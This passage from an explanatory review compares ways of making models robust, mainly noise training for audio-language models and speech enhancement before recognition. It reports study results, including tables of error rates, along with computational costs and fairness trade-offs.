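Luo and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Omni on 3,600 questions about music, speech and other sounds, with noise at −10 dB. The training they tested raised accuracy on noisy recordings from 59.33% to 62.94%, recovering about a fifth of the accuracy lost to noise. Ordinary training on noisy recordings and correct answers reached only 60.31%. Accuracy on clean recordings also rose with the tested training, from 76.56% to 77.56%.

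Qwen gained 8.7 points on everyday sounds, 2.1 on speech and 0.2 on music. Two other models gained less than one point on average. On a set of 1,200 questions, Qwen's gain shrank from 6.0 points at −10 dB to 1.2 at 0 dB, and at 10 dB the trained model was 1.3 points worse than the original. Across 15 other kinds of distortion, including echo, clipping and compression, accuracy fell by an average of 0.5 points.

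A control experiment raises doubts about whether the model learned to use sound better. On 1,200 questions, the original model got 57.3% right with the noisy recording and 55.0% with silence, so the recording barely helped. After training, it got 63.3% right with the recording and 59.3% with silence, gains of 6.0 and 4.3 points. Much of the improvement probably comes from better guesses based on the written question and answer options. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that greater reliance on the sound may not explain the whole gain.

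### Does cleaning the audio first help?

A developer who can't retrain a recogniser could instead run each recording through speech enhancement, software that removes noise. This used to be standard practice and helped older recognisers trained on clean speech, but it often makes modern ones less accurate.

*When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025) tested one enhancement program, MetricGAN+, with four recognisers. It used 500 recordings of mock medical consultations in ten conditions: the original sound and nine kinds or levels of added noise. Enhancement increased errors in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. The table shows WERs with background hospital noise at 10 dB, after the researchers standardised numbers and units in the transcripts.

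| Recogniser | Noisy recording | After enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.8% | 25.8% |
| Parakeet-TDT-1.1B | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 7.3% | 12.3% |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2% | 9.2% |

MetricGAN+ was trained to improve speech on measures of how good it sounds to people, and it turns down the parts of the spectrogram that it identifies as noise. *Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition* (2026) describes two common explanations for the harm. The program may leave artefacts that were absent from the recogniser's training data, or it may remove faint parts of the speech that the recogniser was using. Both are consistent with the finding that enhancement raised the error rate by 1.3 to 3.2 points even when Chondhekar and colleagues had added no noise.

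The study tests only one enhancement program, from 2021, and its researchers work for EkaCare, the company that makes Parrotlet-a. Its loudest background noise was 10 dB, a level at which modern recognisers lose little accuracy, so enhancement could not have helped much.

*EchoDistill* tests three noise-removal methods at −10 dB. On questions about speech, every method lowered the accuracy of every model, by 1.2 to 8.8 points. Results on everyday sounds were mixed, and one method improved Qwen's accuracy by 2.6 points. A newer program may not solve the problem either. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) reports harm from using SAM-Audio, a recent sound-separation model, before Whisper on Bengali and English speech.

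Enhancement can still help when a recogniser is poorly suited to the speech. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) reports that enhancement improved Whisper's recognition of speech by people with impaired control of their speech muscles. After the researchers trained Whisper on such speech, enhancement generally did not improve recognition further.

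It can also help when the enhancement takes the recogniser into account. *Joint Enhancement and Classification using Coupled Diffusion Models of Signals and Logits* (2026) refines the sound and the recogniser's predictions together, and reports lower WERs for Whisper base than enhancing the sound alone. A cheaper remedy is to mix some of the original recording back in:

input = w × noisy recording + (1 − w) × enhanced recording

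This restores some of the speech that the enhancement removed, along with some of the noise.

### Comparing the costs

The methods differ in when they require computation. Hiding words takes almost none, but it must be done for every input. Speech enhancement runs a second model on every recording, which can slow transcription considerably if that model refines the sound over many steps.

The training methods add no computation when the model answers. Each training run took Demir and colleagues about 30 hours on three large GPUs, and Pranida and colleagues used more than 240 GPU-hours for all their experiments. *EchoDistill* also needs a clean and a noisy version of every training recording. Adding noise to clean recordings is an easy way to make these pairs, but then the model trains only on artificial mixtures.

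| Method | Effect on unedited inputs | Information it can lose | Where it worked poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding identity words | AUC almost unchanged | Which group a text mentions | Words not on the list |
| Logit pairing | AUC almost unchanged, but more toxic comments missed | Insults aimed at one group | Words not used in training |
| Reward matching | Similar rewards on prompts that mention no group | Some differences that a correct answer needs | Yes-or-no decisions after mixed training |
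| Noise training | WER 0.4 to 1.4 points higher for Whisper large-v3 | None by design | Javanese at −15 dB and below |
| *EchoDistill* | Accuracy 1 point higher for Qwen | None by design | Mild noise, echo and other distortions |
| Speech enhancement | WER 1.3 to 3.2 points higher | Faint speech sounds | Most modern recognisers tested |

An average over all inputs can hide worse performance on a small group of them. Garg and colleagues' classifier missed more abuse of the groups it was supposed to treat fairly, although its AUC barely changed. A developer would need to test such inputs separately, and also test identity words and noises that were not used in training.

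Hiding pronouns in a hotel review is easy and loses nothing relevant to the sentiment. In medical triage, age and gender can affect the right answer, so a developer would do better to penalise differences in output only on cases that doctors have judged to need the same answer. Having doctors label the cases may cost more than the computation.
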